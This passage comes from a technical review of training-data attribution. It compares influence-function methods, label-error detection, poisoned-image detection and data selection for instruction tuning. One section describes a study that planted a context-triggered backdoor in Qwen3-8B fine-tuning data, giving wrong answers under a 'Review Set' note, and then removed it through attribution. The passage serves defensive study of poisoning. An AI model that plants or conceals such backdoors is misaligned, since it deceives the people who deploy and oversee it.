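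Bae and colleagues note in their paper on the PBRF that researchers often test attribution methods on how well they recover corrupted examples, because influence estimates for neural networks match retraining poorly. They object to using such indirect tests to develop better estimators, since someone who improves one part of the calculation, such as the solver for the inverse Hessian, needs to know whether the estimate itself became more accurate.

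### An approximation that detects as well as the exact formula

A more accurate estimate of influence does not always find more wrong labels. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a shortcut for computing influence functions. The standard calculation averages one matrix per training example and then inverts the average. DataInf inverts each matrix first, which is easy because of the matrices' special form, and then averages the inverses. The two results generally differ. For example, the inverse of the average of 1 and 3 is 0.5, while the average of their inverses is about 0.67.

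Kwon and colleagues tested DataInf on RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, a technique that trains only small added matrices, on four two-class datasets from GLUE, a collection of language tasks: MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases), SST2 (sentiment), WNLI (inference) and QQP (pairs of questions). In each dataset, they flipped 20% of the training labels and scored every training example by its influence on the average validation loss. They compared DataInf with gradient similarity, with LiSSA, an iterative approximation to the influence function, and with the exact influence formula.

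DataInf had a clearly higher AUC than gradient similarity and LiSSA on all four datasets. It did about as well as the exact formula overall, and sometimes better. Kwon and colleagues plot the AUCs, averaged over 20 runs, but do not list them. For 4,500 examples from QQP, DataInf took 13 seconds and the exact formula took 11,279 seconds (more than three hours).

On MRPC, with the smallest LoRA matrices, DataInf's scores had a correlation of only 0.64 with the exact ones. If detection depended entirely on how accurately a method computes influence, DataInf should not have matched the exact formula, let alone beaten it. Accuracy was still relevant, however. The correlations were 0.50 for gradient similarity and 0.45 for LiSSA, so DataInf was both the closest to the exact scores and the best detector of the three approximations.

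Kwon and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that the exact influence function "is not designed for detecting mislabeled data". A correctly labeled example can have a large influence if it is ambiguous and lies near the boundary between the classes, so a method that measures influence correctly will rank some correctly labeled examples above mislabeled ones. If so, the exact formula does worse on this test because it measures influence correctly. The other is that damping, the stabilizing term added before the inversion, makes the exact scores worse. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and they leave the question to future work.

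Here, "exact" refers only to the calculation of a damped formula that treats each layer separately and replaces the Hessian with a matrix built from gradients. The experiment did not compare the scores with leave-one-out retraining. It therefore shows that a method's success at detecting wrong labels can differ from its accuracy in computing this formula. It does not show which scores would have predicted retraining better.

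In a further experiment, Kwon and colleagues kept the 70% of examples with the most beneficial scores and trained a new model on them. On every dataset except MRPC, the model trained on DataInf's selection was more accurate than one trained on all the data. They compared DataInf with the other approximations, random selection and the full dataset, but not with the exact formula, so we don't know whether the exact formula would have selected data that makes a better model. They acknowledge that the field has few quantitative measures of how useful influence scores are, and describe their own tests as proxies.

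### Poisoned images with little leave-one-out effect

In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted a different kind of error and did retrain models without individual examples. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Among 49,970 training images, they placed 20 with a red square and the label an attacker wanted. A model trained on this data learns to give that label to other images with the square.

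Lin and colleagues computed the influence of each training image on the average loss over 20 such test images. Only 2 of the 20 poisoned images were among the 190 with the highest scores. A random order would put 0.08 of them there on average, so the ranking is better than chance, but it is useless for cleaning a dataset.

To check whether the influence function had failed because it estimated leave-one-out effects badly, Lin and colleagues trained 39 more models, each without one image. They left out the ten images with the highest scores, the ten with the lowest, and every remaining poisoned image. Many poisoned images had leave-one-out effects almost as low as those of clean images. Lin and colleagues conclude that even a more precise estimate of these effects would not find the poison. They trained only one model per omitted image, so the measurements are noisy and could have hidden a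 small real effect. But anyone using leave-one-out effects to find the poison this way would face the same noise.

So a score that measured leave-one-out effects perfectly could fail this detection test, and a score that ranked all 20 poisoned images at the top would misrepresent many of their individual effects. This is probably because the poisoned images are redundant. In a similar dataset with 50 poisoned images, Lin and colleagues found that the model's confidence in the attacker's label fell only when they randomly removed more than half of all training images.

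A simple model of redundancy makes this clearer. Suppose the attack works whenever the training set contains at least 5 of the 20 poisoned images. Removing any one leaves 19, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. Now draw a random subset that includes each of the other images with probability 0.2, and then add one particular poisoned image. The addition makes the attack work if the subset already contained exactly 4 of the other 19, which happens with probability

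$$\binom{19}{4}\,0.2^4\,0.8^{15}\approx 0.22.$$

With an inclusion probability of 0.5, the same calculation gives less than 0.01. So each poisoned image has a considerable effect when data is scarce but almost none when data is plentiful.

Lin and colleagues built their own method on this observation. They define the average marginal effect of an example as the average change in the model's behavior when the example is added to random subsets of various sizes. This generalizes the Data Shapley value. To estimate it, they train models on many random subsets and fit a sparse linear regression that predicts each model's behavior from the examples in its subset. On the data with 20 poisoned images, this took about 2,500 models. On average, 95% of the images the method selected were poisoned, and it found 59% of the poisoned images. Changing the training data could therefore expose the poison,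 but removing a single image from the full dataset was the wrong way to do it.

They also tested whether a method could find the images that caused a particular wrong prediction. They planted three attacks at once, each with 20 images and the trigger in a different place. A simple count of poisoned images here would give a method credit for finding the wrong attack. SCAn, a poison detector that looks for outliers in the model's activations, grouped nearly all the poisoned images together, regardless of attack, along with many clean ones. The average marginal effect picked out images from the relevant attack with 96% to 97% precision and found 66% to 90% of that attack's images.

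Representer Points, an older method, multiplies the similarity between a training example and the query by a number for the example's general importance to the model. With its default settings, it did better than Lin and colleagues' method on handwritten characters with flipped labels, but failed on both CIFAR-10 datasets with planted triggers. This is the reverse of what one would want from attribution. Lin and colleagues examined the failures and found that two random clean queries with the same predicted label often shared more than 70% of the selected images, because the importance term largely outweighed similarity to the query. A list that barely changes with the query may still be enough to find flipped labels, because those errors can be detected without a query.

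### When removing the detected examples helps

In most of the results so far, success at detecting wrong labels has not matched the effect on the model. The two agree much better in the experiments of Li and colleagues, who retrained models after removing the highest-ranked examples. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% of the labels wrong, and scored each image by its estimated harm to predictions on 5,000 other images with verified labels.

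Li and colleagues' main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of wrong labels among the examples inspected so far, and recall is the share of all wrong labels already found. A random ranking has an AUPRC of about 0.2 here, which is the share of wrong labels, and a perfect ranking has 1. They varied both the attribution method and the behavior surrogate, which was the loss on the verified images, the correct class's logit (the target logit) or the hard margin.

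| Method and surrogate | AUPRC | Wrong labels in top 10% | Change in test accuracy after removing top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, target logit | 0.602 | 83.1% | +3.20 points |
| LiSSA, hard margin | 0.587 | 78.1% | +2.21 points |
| TracIn, loss | 0.349 | 53.7% | +1.06 points |
| Representation similarity | 0.216 | 21.9% | negative |

Methods that were better at detecting wrong labels also gave larger gains in accuracy. Using the logit instead of the loss greatly improved TracIn but lowered LiSSA's AUPRC from 0.535 to 0.421. Representation similarity found barely more wrong labels than a random ranking, and removing the images it selected made the classifier worse, as did removing random images.

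The results also depended on the detection measure. TracIn with the loss had an ordinary AUC of 0.501, which is chance, although more than half of its top 10% had wrong labels. It must therefore have ranked many of the other wrongly labelled images very low. Gradient similarity with the loss had a higher AUPRC than TracIn with the loss (0.401 against 0.349), but the largest accuracy gain that Li and colleagues report for gradient similarity is 0.62 points. The share of wrong labels in the top 10% predicts the order of the gains better, probably because those were the images removed.

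Removing the top 10% took out 4,500 images. With the logit, TracIn removed about 3,740 wrong labels and 760 correct ones, which lowered the share of wrong labels in the remaining data from 20% to about 13%. With the loss, it removed about 2,420 wrong labels, and the share fell only to about 16%. Training on cleaner data usually gives a better classifier, which may be enough to explain the larger gain. A person who found the same number of wrong labels by looking at the pictures might have improved the classifier about as much.

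Li and colleagues compare the removed images with random images from the whole training set, of which only about a fifth have wrong labels. Their result is good evidence that removing the detected group improves the model, but much weaker evidence that the scores rank the wrong labels by the harm they do. To test whether the scores predict effects beyond identifying wrong labels, they would need to compare the removed images with a random batch containing the same numbers of wrong and correct labels.

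Retraining can't reliably measure the effect of removing a small number of images, even when nearly all of them are known to be mislabeled. In the top 1%, or 450 images, gradient similarity with the logit identified wrong labels with 99.5% precision. Yet the accuracy changes after removing the top 1% were too unstable to support a conclusion about any method. Li and colleagues attribute this to small changes in which images are selected, and ordinary variation between training runs probably contributed.

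They also tested how much of the detection comes from the training example's own error. They multiplied representation similarity by a signal from the training loss, a signal from the behavior on the query, or both. The training signal alone raised the AUPRC from 0.218 to 0.337. The query signal alone raised it to at most 0.224, and adding it to the training signal didn't improve the result further. For this score, the useful signal was how badly the model fit the example's label, as we would expect from the logistic regression formula. This isn't true of every method, since TracIn's results depended heavily on the query's behavior surrogate.

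### Wrong answers and a backdoor in a language model

Li and colleagues also planted two kinds of errors that a method can't tell apart without using the query. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions with answers and written explanations. In 500 examples they changed the final answer but kept the explanation, so an example might correctly explain why a car key is about two inches long and then choose two feet. In another 500 they kept the right answer but replaced the explanation with one from a different question.

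Each score was tested on finding one kind of error, and flagging the other kind counted as a false alarm. For wrong answers, surrogates based on the answer token had AUPRCs of 0.64 to 0.94, while the loss on the explanation had AUPRCs of 0.11 to 0.13, near the chance level of 0.10. The order reversed for wrong explanations, where gradient similarity reached 0.596 with the loss on the explanation and 0.242 with the answer margin. An example can therefore be harmful for one behavior and harmless for another, which a single list of "bad" examples doesn't show.

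The signals that helped representation similarity were also different here. Neither the training signal nor the query signal was enough alone, but together they raised the AUPRC from 0.100 to 0.984 for wrong answers and from 0.102 to 0.509 for wrong explanations. Presumably a score has to connect the particular error in the training example with the particular answer being investigated. This makes the test more informative about attribution than random flips, where a poor fit to an example is already a useful sign that its label is wrong.

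The most demanding planted error was a backdoor that depended on context. Training examples gave a wrong answer when the question came from a "Review Set" and included a note about a "calibration protocol", but the right answer when the same kind of note appeared in a "Practice Set". The data contained 500 examples of each kind and 4,000 clean ones, so searching for the note alone would find as many harmless examples as poisoned ones.

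TracIn had an AUPRC of 0.872 when it used the answer logit and 0.481 when it used the loss on the whole response. With the answer logit, it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless examples containing the note. Representation similarity had an AUPRC of 0.492 but flagged 21% of those examples, about twice as many as random selection, so it was partly detecting the note rather than the poison. But when Li and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the backdoor was weaker, representation similarity had the higher AUPRC, at 0.626 compared with 0.464 for TracIn with the answer logit.

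For Qwen3-8B, they then removed the 500 examples ranked highest by TracIn with the answer logit and retrained the model. This cut the attack's success rate on triggered questions from 80.9% to 5.3%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. Removing all the poisoned examples, using the answer key, cut the success rate to 5.0%. Gradient similarity, TRAK and LESS had found few of the poisoned examples, and removing the examples they ranked highest left the success rate near its original level.

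This is strong evidence that TracIn identified a group of examples responsible for the backdoor. About 84% of the removed examples were poisoned, so roughly 420 of the 500 poisoned examples were gone, and the remaining 80 were not enough to keep the attack working. The experiment doesn't show whether the 420 were individually more influential than the 80. Removing a random 420 of the poisoned examples might have stopped the attack just as well. If the redundancy that Lin and colleagues found also applies here, removing any single one of the 500 would have left the attack intact.

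Thus, when the planted examples jointly caused the measured behavior and the experimenters removed enough of them at once, finding most of the group was nearly the same as finding the cause. When 20 poisoned images were redundant, however, finding one of them was different from finding an image whose removal matters. The agreement between detection and effect also depended heavily on the surrogate. The comparisons above identify the best surrogate by using knowledge of which examples were planted, which an engineer with an unknown fault would not have.

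### Mistakes that annotators make

All of these experiments count errors that the experimenters planted. Mistakes by human annotators are likely to be harder to find, because they are seldom random. People tend to mislabel ambiguous examples, for which the model's predictions are also uncertain.

In the formula for the spam filter, an obvious advertisement with a flipped label might have $p=0.01$, and so a squared error of 0.98. If a newsletter that readers would disagree about has the wrong label, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.4, the squared error is 0.36. An equally ambiguous newsletter with the right label and a probability of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16. The wrong label's squared error is only about twice the right one's, so a modest difference in leverage can reverse their order. Kwon and colleagues suspect that correctly labeled borderline examples, like the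 second newsletter, lower the exact influence function's detection score.

Consistent mistakes may be even harder to detect. Suppose an annotation team labels every husky in a photo collection as a wolf. Because the wrong labels are consistent, the model learns them easily and has a low loss on each. Removing one photo barely changes the model, because the others have the same wrong label. Self-influence would be low for all of them, even though together they cause the model's errors on huskies.

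## Data selection contests against similarity and random baselines

Data selection tests train a model on the examples a method chooses, so the result depends on what those examples do in training, whereas tests with wrong labels can end with a count of the errors found. Usually, several methods choose the same number of examples from one pool, researchers train a copy of the same model on each selection, and the method whose model scores highest wins. A gradient-based method may win because it predicted the effects of the training data, but it may also win because its selection was closer to the target task in subject or format, was more varied, or contained longer texts.

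### How LESS chooses examples

Many recent contests include *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for instruction tuning, in which a language model trains on pairs of instructions and responses. The user has a large mixed pool of such pairs and a few examples of the skill the model should learn.

LESS begins with a warm-up. It trains the model with LoRA for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool and saves a checkpoint after each epoch. The warm-up gets around a circularity, because an example's effect depends on the state of the model, which depends in turn on the data that the user has yet to choose. At each checkpoint, LESS computes the update that the Adam optimizer would make for every candidate. Adam is the usual optimizer for language models and rescales gradients using a record of earlier ones. A random projection compresses each update to 8,192 numbers, and LESS compresses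 the gradients of the target examples in the same way. The score of candidate $z$ for target example $q$ is

$$\tau(q,z)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla L(q,\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the checkpoint after epoch $i$, $\bar\eta_i$ the average learning rate in that epoch, and $\Gamma$ the Adam update. If the target task has several subtasks, LESS averages the target gradients within each subtask and gives a candidate the score of its best match. It keeps the top 5%, or about 13,500 of 270,000 examples in the original experiments, and the user trains a new model on them.

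LESS is TracIn adapted to Adam, except that it uses a cosine where a first-order expansion gives a dot product. Xia and colleagues also tried the dot product, but it selected too many short responses and led to markedly worse models. The gradient of a response is an average over its tokens, and these averages tend to be larger for short responses. Suppose a short response has a gradient with norm 4 and a cosine of 0.3 with the target, while a long one has a gradient with norm 1 and a cosine of 0.9. The dot products are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short response ranks higher. LESS fixes this and selects better data by discarding the norm, which the derivation uses to predict the size of an effect.

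Xia and colleagues tested LESS on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TyDiQA (questions about passages in nine languages) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). Training on the 5% of the data that LESS selected often gave better results than training on the whole pool.

Such a win shows that one set of 13,500 examples, taken together, was better for this model and task than the rival sets of the same size. Like the deletion of two examples out of ten, it doesn't test the ranking of examples within the set or among the 256,500 rejected ones. It also can't show whether a rejected example would have done harm or just slightly less good, or whether the predicted effects are the right size.

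### Hidden states against gradients

A score that uses no gradients can win such a contest. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew a pool of 200,000 examples from the 5.8 million collected for Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model. Each method chose 10,000 examples from the pool for each of seven tasks, and the researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on each selection. Their own method, RDS+, measures representation similarity. It averages the untuned model's last-layer activations over each text, giving later tokens more weight, and compares these averages by cosine similarity.

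| Method | What it compares | Average score, 200,000 pool | Average score, 5.8 million pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | The model's hidden states | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | Gradients | 44.2 | not run |
| NV-Embed-v2 | Text embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| GTR | Text embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Random, balanced over sources | Nothing | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Random | Nothing | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Highest loss | Nothing | 34.2 | 30.4 |

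On the smaller pool, RDS+ beat LESS by 2.2 points, but most of this gap comes from one task, short programming problems, where RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS scored 19.6. Over the other six tasks, the average gap was only about half a point, and LESS was ahead on TyDiQA and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Ivison and colleagues trained only one model per method and task, except for the random baselines, which they ran three times. The table is therefore weak evidence that hidden states are better than gradients, but better evidence that a method can roughly match LESS without estimating the effect of any training example.

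Ivison and colleagues didn't run LESS on the large pool, because computing gradients three times for 5.8 million examples exceeded their compute budget. RDS+ improved with the larger pool and finished more than nine points above random selection. Four of the seven methods they tested on both pools did worse when selecting from the larger one.

Some of the gains can be achieved without scoring individual examples. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, a random sample from the smaller pool gave a result of 18.4. Drawing equally from each source dataset raised this to 33.2, and LESS reached 37.9. Balancing the sources alone produced about three quarters of LESS's gain over random selection. The pool consists mostly of two large collections, so a method can do well on AlpacaEval by taking less from them, even if it can't separate good examples from bad ones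 within a source.

The choice of similarity space also affects the result. Ivison and colleagues compared two text encoders, GTR and NV-Embed-v2, using cosine similarity and the same selection rule for both. On the large pool, GTR averaged 46.4 and NV-Embed-v2 averaged 41.6. Nearly all of the gap again comes from one task, AlpacaEval, where they scored 43.8 and 10.9. Their averages over the other six tasks differ by less than 0.2. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) makes a smaller change, reducing the dimension of the representations before comparing them. When selecting 70,000 and 100,000 examples from two million, its better variant outperformed RDS+ by 1.36 and 1.54 points on average. None of these methods estimates the effects of training, so the differences between them can't come from better estimates of those effects.

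### Distance to the target in gradient space

Selection methods differ both in how they represent examples and in how they use scores to choose a set, and most comparisons change both at once. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately. It compared LESS's gradients, RDS+ and GTR embeddings by selecting between 500 and 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000 and training Llama 2 7B on them. The tasks were BBH, GSM8K, TyDiQA, programming problems and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

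Their most informative experiment also tested the lower ranks. For each representation, they ordered the whole pool by closeness to the target examples, divided it into ten groups, and trained a model on 500 examples from each group. With gradients, the loss on the target examples rose steadily with distance on all five tasks. With the other two representations, the relation was weak or inconsistent, and in some cases the farthest group gave the lowest loss. When they divided the closest tenth into ten again, the gradient order still predicted the loss.

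This comes closer to testing counterfactual validity than an ordinary contest does because, like LDS, it compares a ranking computed from scores with the measured behavior of models trained on different data. It covers ten groups per task rather than single examples, and the counterfactual is adding 500 examples to an untuned model. Nayak and colleagues also measured loss on the same target examples they had used to produce the ranking. Within these limits, gradient scores predicted something about training that similarity of hidden states or text embeddings did not.

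The prediction was less useful for selecting data that raised task scores. In the closest group, GTR embeddings gave higher task scores than gradients on four of the five tasks, although the loss on the target examples was much higher. A gradient score estimates the change in loss on particular reference answers, but a model can get better at solving problems without giving those answers more probability. Within the closest tenth, task scores differed little however the examples were ordered, so many different sets of 500 examples would have done about equally well, and winning a contest is weak evidence about which examples mattered.

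When all three representations used the same selection rule, LESS gave the best task scores on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, and RDS+ gave the best on GSM8K. Random selection was competitive on the programming problems at larger budgets. When Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with a newer pool, Dolci Instruct, RDS+ and GTR often matched or beat LESS on BBH, GSM8K and the programming problems, while LESS kept its lead on TyDiQA. Although several task results changed with the pool, gradient distance still reliably predicted the loss on the target examples, which was the direct test of its predictions.

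The rule that turns scores into a selected set can also affect whether a method wins, because some rules cover the target examples better than others. Suppose one target example is about arithmetic and another about history. The best history texts in the pool have a cosine of 0.9 with their target, and the best arithmetic texts only 0.5. LESS's original rule ranks candidates by their best match, which could fill the whole budget with history. A round-robin rule, which Ivison and colleagues used, picks the closest remaining candidate for each target example in turn, so both subjects get an equal share. With LESS's gradients held fixed, Nayak and colleagues found that the original rule did consistently worse than the others on three of the five tasks. Round-robin tended to be best at small budgets. At larger ones, rules that match the selected set as a whole to the target examples were better.

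It is also unclear which model's training the scores describe. If LESS won by estimating effects on Llama 2 7B, one would expect gradients from Llama 2 7B to work best. Nayak and colleagues computed gradients with much smaller models and trained Llama 2 7B on the examples selected. At higher budgets, selections by smaller models beat those by Llama 2 7B on three of the five tasks. Two models with 135 million parameters matched or beat random selection on every task, although one with 160 million was no better than random on several. Xia and colleagues had also found that small models could select data for larger ones, and present this as an advantage, which it is for saving compute. These results may mean that training examples have similar effects on different models, or that gradients provide a good space for measuring similarity whichever model they come from. A contest can't distinguish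 between these explanations, because both predict a good selection.

Nayak and colleagues also offer a theory of why such methods work. They argue that the common selection rules all approximately minimize a distance between the selected set $S$ and the target examples $Q$. This part is an interpretation. What they prove is a bound on the loss on test data $T$ after training on $S$:

$$L_T(\theta_S)\;\le\; W_1(S,Q)+W_1(Q,T)+L_S(\theta_S)+\text{other terms}.$$

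The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between two sets is the smallest average distance that the points of one must move to turn it into the other. Bringing $S$ closer to $Q$ lowers the first term. The other terms account for sampling error and the possibility that no single model fits all three datasets well. A low distance therefore does not guarantee a good selection, since a set can be close to the target and still be full of contradictions.

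The bound supports selection by similarity in any space that meets its assumptions, so it can't explain why distance between gradients predicted the loss but distance between hidden states didn't. Another theorem bounds the advantage of the closest possible set over a random one. The part of this bound that depends on the budget $B$ shrinks mainly as $B^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the space. With LESS's 8,192 dimensions, raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers that part by less than 0.04%. The advantage that Nayak and colleagues measured did shrink as budgets grew, but a bound that changes this little hardly explains it. They note that the effective dimension could be much lower, which would make the bound more informative.

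### Length and wording

Nayak and colleagues found that LESS selected shorter texts than RDS+ or GTR for every task, even though its cosine similarity is supposed to remove the preference for short responses. They suspect that longer texts partly explain why the other two methods did well at larger budgets. When a contest fixes the number of examples, methods that choose long ones have an advantage because the model trains on more text.

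Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) included a baseline for this rival explanation in *DeGMatch*. They selected 10,000 of 93,000 worked solutions to math problems, trained a seven-billion-parameter math model on them, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks.

| Method | Training tokens per epoch | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DeGMatch | 86.9 million | 60.73 |
| Longest solutions | 142.3 million | 58.73 |
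| RDS+ | 85.2 million | 58.19 |
| LESS | 70.6 million | 56.98 |
| Random | 60.3 million | 55.03 |

Choosing the longest solutions, without reference to the target, beat both LESS and RDS+, and used about twice as many tokens as LESS. Across the ten methods that Lee and colleagues report with this budget of 10,000 examples, the Spearman correlation between the number of tokens and the average score is about 0.85, so someone could have predicted most of the ranking from token counts alone. Length may not be the cause, because longer solutions may also come from harder problems.

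LESS beat random selection by about two points but used 17% more tokens, so it's hard to say how much of its gain came from length. DeGMatch uses text embeddings to find problems related to the target, then ranks their solutions by gradients. It scored 2.5 points higher than RDS+ with about as many tokens, so length can't explain that gap. But because DeGMatch combines two signals, the comparison doesn't show how much the gradients contributed.

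Unlike LESS, DeGMatch removes what the gradients of all candidates have in common. Lee and colleagues found that 50 directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variance in the gradients and were much the same for different targets. They then tried to identify which of five targets had produced a ranking. They succeeded 56% of the time with rankings based only on the 50 shared directions, and 71% of the time with rankings that excluded them. So on long solutions, much of a plain gradient score reflects features of the candidate that have little to do with which target was chosen. Such a score can still beat random selection if it favors solutions that are good for any math benchmark.

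Xia and colleagues report that LESS selects examples requiring similar reasoning, where other methods often match language or topic. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) tested how far this holds by slightly changing the wording or format of the target examples while keeping their content. They ran LESS with five versions of each target set and compared the selected top 5%. The average Jaccard similarity, the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in either, was 48% on Llama 2 7B and 40% on Qwen3-4B, a newer model. Two selections of equal size with a similarity of 48% share about 65% of their examples. The lowest similarity was 13%, for GSM8K on Qwen3-4B, or about 23% of examples shared.

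That is far more than the roughly 5% overlap expected by chance, but a user who wants to know which examples teach arithmetic would get quite different answers depending on a phrase in the prompt. The scores may still be correct predictions, because training may affect two wordings of a question differently. Each set of scores would then apply to one wording, while the user wanted to know about arithmetic in general. Gu and colleagues changed the method to combine a text-embedding score with gradients from a single layer that reacts less to wording. This raised the average similarity to 58% and 49%. Training on the new selections beat training on random ones by 2.1 points on Llama 2 7B and 1.0 on Qwen3-4B.

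### Predicting the outcome of training

Engstrom, Feldmann and Madry (2024), in *DSDM*, start from the counterfactual question. They want the subset of a given size that would give the lowest loss on a target task after training. Finding it directly would mean training a model on every possible subset, so they use a datamodel, a function that predicts the loss from the list of included examples. Theirs is linear:

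$$\hat L(S)=\sum_{z\in S} w_z .$$

DSDM gives each example a fixed weight and selects the examples with the lowest weights. Lin and colleagues fitted such weights by regression on models trained on random subsets. That would have required too much compute here, so Engstrom and colleagues estimated the weights with an adapted version of TRAK, using models with 125 million parameters. DSDM is meant to predict the results of retraining, but its predictions come from gradients rather than from a regression on many training runs.

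Engstrom and colleagues selected training text from C4, a cleaned web crawl, which was cut into about 217 million pieces. For each of four target tasks, they trained 125-million-parameter models from scratch on the selected text. They compared DSDM with random selection and with two methods that choose text resembling the target. One uses a classifier that separates target text from web text, and the other matches the frequencies of short word sequences. DSDM beat random selection on all four tasks. The two similarity methods did not consistently beat random selection, and failed to on SQuAD, a reading comprehension task, and on a set of algorithm problems.

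For SQuAD, the similarity methods chose encyclopedic prose like the passages in the test. DSDM chose text that contained questions and answers in some form, such as an advertisement for sofas or a dictionary entry. Some of its selections for other tasks looked like nonsense, yet training on them produced the best models. A person judging by eye would probably have preferred the similarity methods' selections.

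Engstrom and colleagues also tested text below the top of the ranking. Performance fell as they selected larger fractions of C4, as expected if the lower-ranked text is less useful. For SQuAD, training on the text that DSDM ranked last was worse than training on random text, even though much of the last-ranked text contained questions and answers. Unlike better performance at a single selection size, both results are evidence that the weights carry information about effects throughout the ranking, though only for large groups of examples.

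In a broader test, DSDM selected data for three tasks at once, and models of up to 1.8 billion parameters were evaluated on other benchmarks. Models trained on DSDM's selections matched models trained on random data with twice the compute. Methods that select text for its similarity to high-quality sources did no better than random selection.

The similarity methods that failed in the DSDM experiments compared words and short phrases. In later experiments by Ivison and colleagues, RDS+, which compares hidden states, beat random selection by a wide margin. Those experiments fine-tuned an existing model, while DSDM selected data for training from scratch, so the results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that similar wording is a poor guide to useful data, but that similarity in a model's own representations can be a good one. One weakness of the linear datamodel is that an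 example's weight doesn't depend on what else is selected.

### When good examples make a poor set

Data Shapley also gives each example one fixed value, and selecting data by these values can do no better than chance, even when they are computed exactly. Wang and colleagues identify a class of accuracy functions, called monotonically transformed modular functions, for which Data Shapley selects optimally. In these functions, each example has a weight, and accuracy depends only on the sum of the selected examples' weights and never falls as that sum rises. Each further example may add less than the one before, but which of two examples is better to add can't depend on what the set already contains.

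Redundancy breaks this condition in the three-client example, where clients 1 and 2 own the same data. Client 1 alone gives an accuracy of 2/3 and client 3 alone gives 1/3, so client 1 must have the larger weight. Adding client 2 to each should preserve that order, but clients 1 and 2 together still give 2/3, while clients 2 and 3 give 1. No fixed weights can produce both comparisons, because the value of client 1 depends on whether client 2 is already in the set. Wang and colleagues use this condition to predict when Data Shapley will select well, and their experiments support the prediction.

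Recent work on groups estimates these interactions directly. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples to the usual sum of individual influences. Let $f$ be the loss on the target task, $N$ the number of training examples and $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ the direction in which example $i$ shifts the parameters. Adding a set $S$ to the training data then changes the target loss by approximately

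$$-\frac1N\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f^\top u_i\;+\;\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}u_i^\top H_f\,u_j ,$$

where $H_f$ is the Hessian of $f$. The first sum is the ordinary estimate. The second is large when the examples push the model in similar directions, and it reduces the predicted benefit. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues show that two similar examples with the same label are redundant, while two similar examples with different labels help more together than separately, because they fix the position of the boundary between the classes.

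Suppose A and its near-copy A′ would each lower the loss by 5, and an unrelated example B would lower it by 3. If A and A′ together lower it by only 6, their interaction reduces the total by 4. Selecting by individual effect gives A and A′, for a total of 6, while A and B would give 8. The selection gives the worse pair even though every individual effect is correct. Heo and colleagues' method selects one example at a time and updates the scores after each choice. Once it has selected A, the score is 1 for A′ and 3 for B, so it selects B.

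Heo and colleagues first tested their estimates by removing groups of similar examples, retraining from scratch, and measuring the change in test loss. On all six combinations of a dataset and a small model, their estimates had a higher rank correlation with the measured changes than ordinary influence did, by as much as 0.67. They chose groups of similar examples because adding up individual influences works badly for such groups, so the gain would probably be smaller for random groups.

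They then used the estimates to select training images for small networks. At small budgets, the images selected with ordinary influence came from only a few classes, and training on them gave worse results than training on random images. With the interaction term, the selections were about as varied as random ones and gave better models at every budget.

Finally, they compared the selection methods on the pool of about 270,000 examples from the LESS experiments. They used each method to select 13,534 examples for each of seven tasks, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the selections, with five runs per method. AQuA in the table is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

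| Method | GSM8K | AQuA | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence with interactions | 52.69 | 30.94 | 66.85 |
| Random | 46.75 | 24.65 | 63.00 |
| NV-Embed | 57.97 | 8.43 | 61.82 |
| LESS | 41.83 | 8.82 | 61.17 |
| RDS+ | 58.44 | 24.65 | 61.09 |
| Ordinary influence | 19.35 | 20.63 | 57.31 |

LESS did worse than random selection on the pool where it had originally done well, though with a different model and different tasks. The whole deficit comes from AQuA, and over the other six tasks LESS is half a point ahead of random. It scored below 9% on AQuA, where guessing among the five options would give about 20%, which suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form. The two similarity methods had an advantage on GSM8K, which Heo and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of its problems, since near-identical ones are easy to retrieve.

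The most useful comparison is between the two influence methods, which differ only in the interaction term. Adding it raised the average by 9.5 points. Ordinary influence may therefore have lost because it ignored redundancy, even if its scores for single examples were reasonable. However, the second sum in the formula includes each example paired with itself, which penalizes examples with large updates, and Xia and colleagues found that short responses tend to have large gradients. Part of the gain could therefore have come from selecting fewer short texts rather than from reducing repetition.

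## Studies that judge the same scores by task results and by retraining

Researchers can test whether task results can stand in for retraining by judging the same attribution methods both ways and comparing the two rankings. Few studies seem to judge methods both ways, and those covered here report both kinds of result without calculating how well the rankings agree. The rank correlations and counts of agreement below therefore come from comparing their published figures.

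### Flipped labels and retraining on small networks

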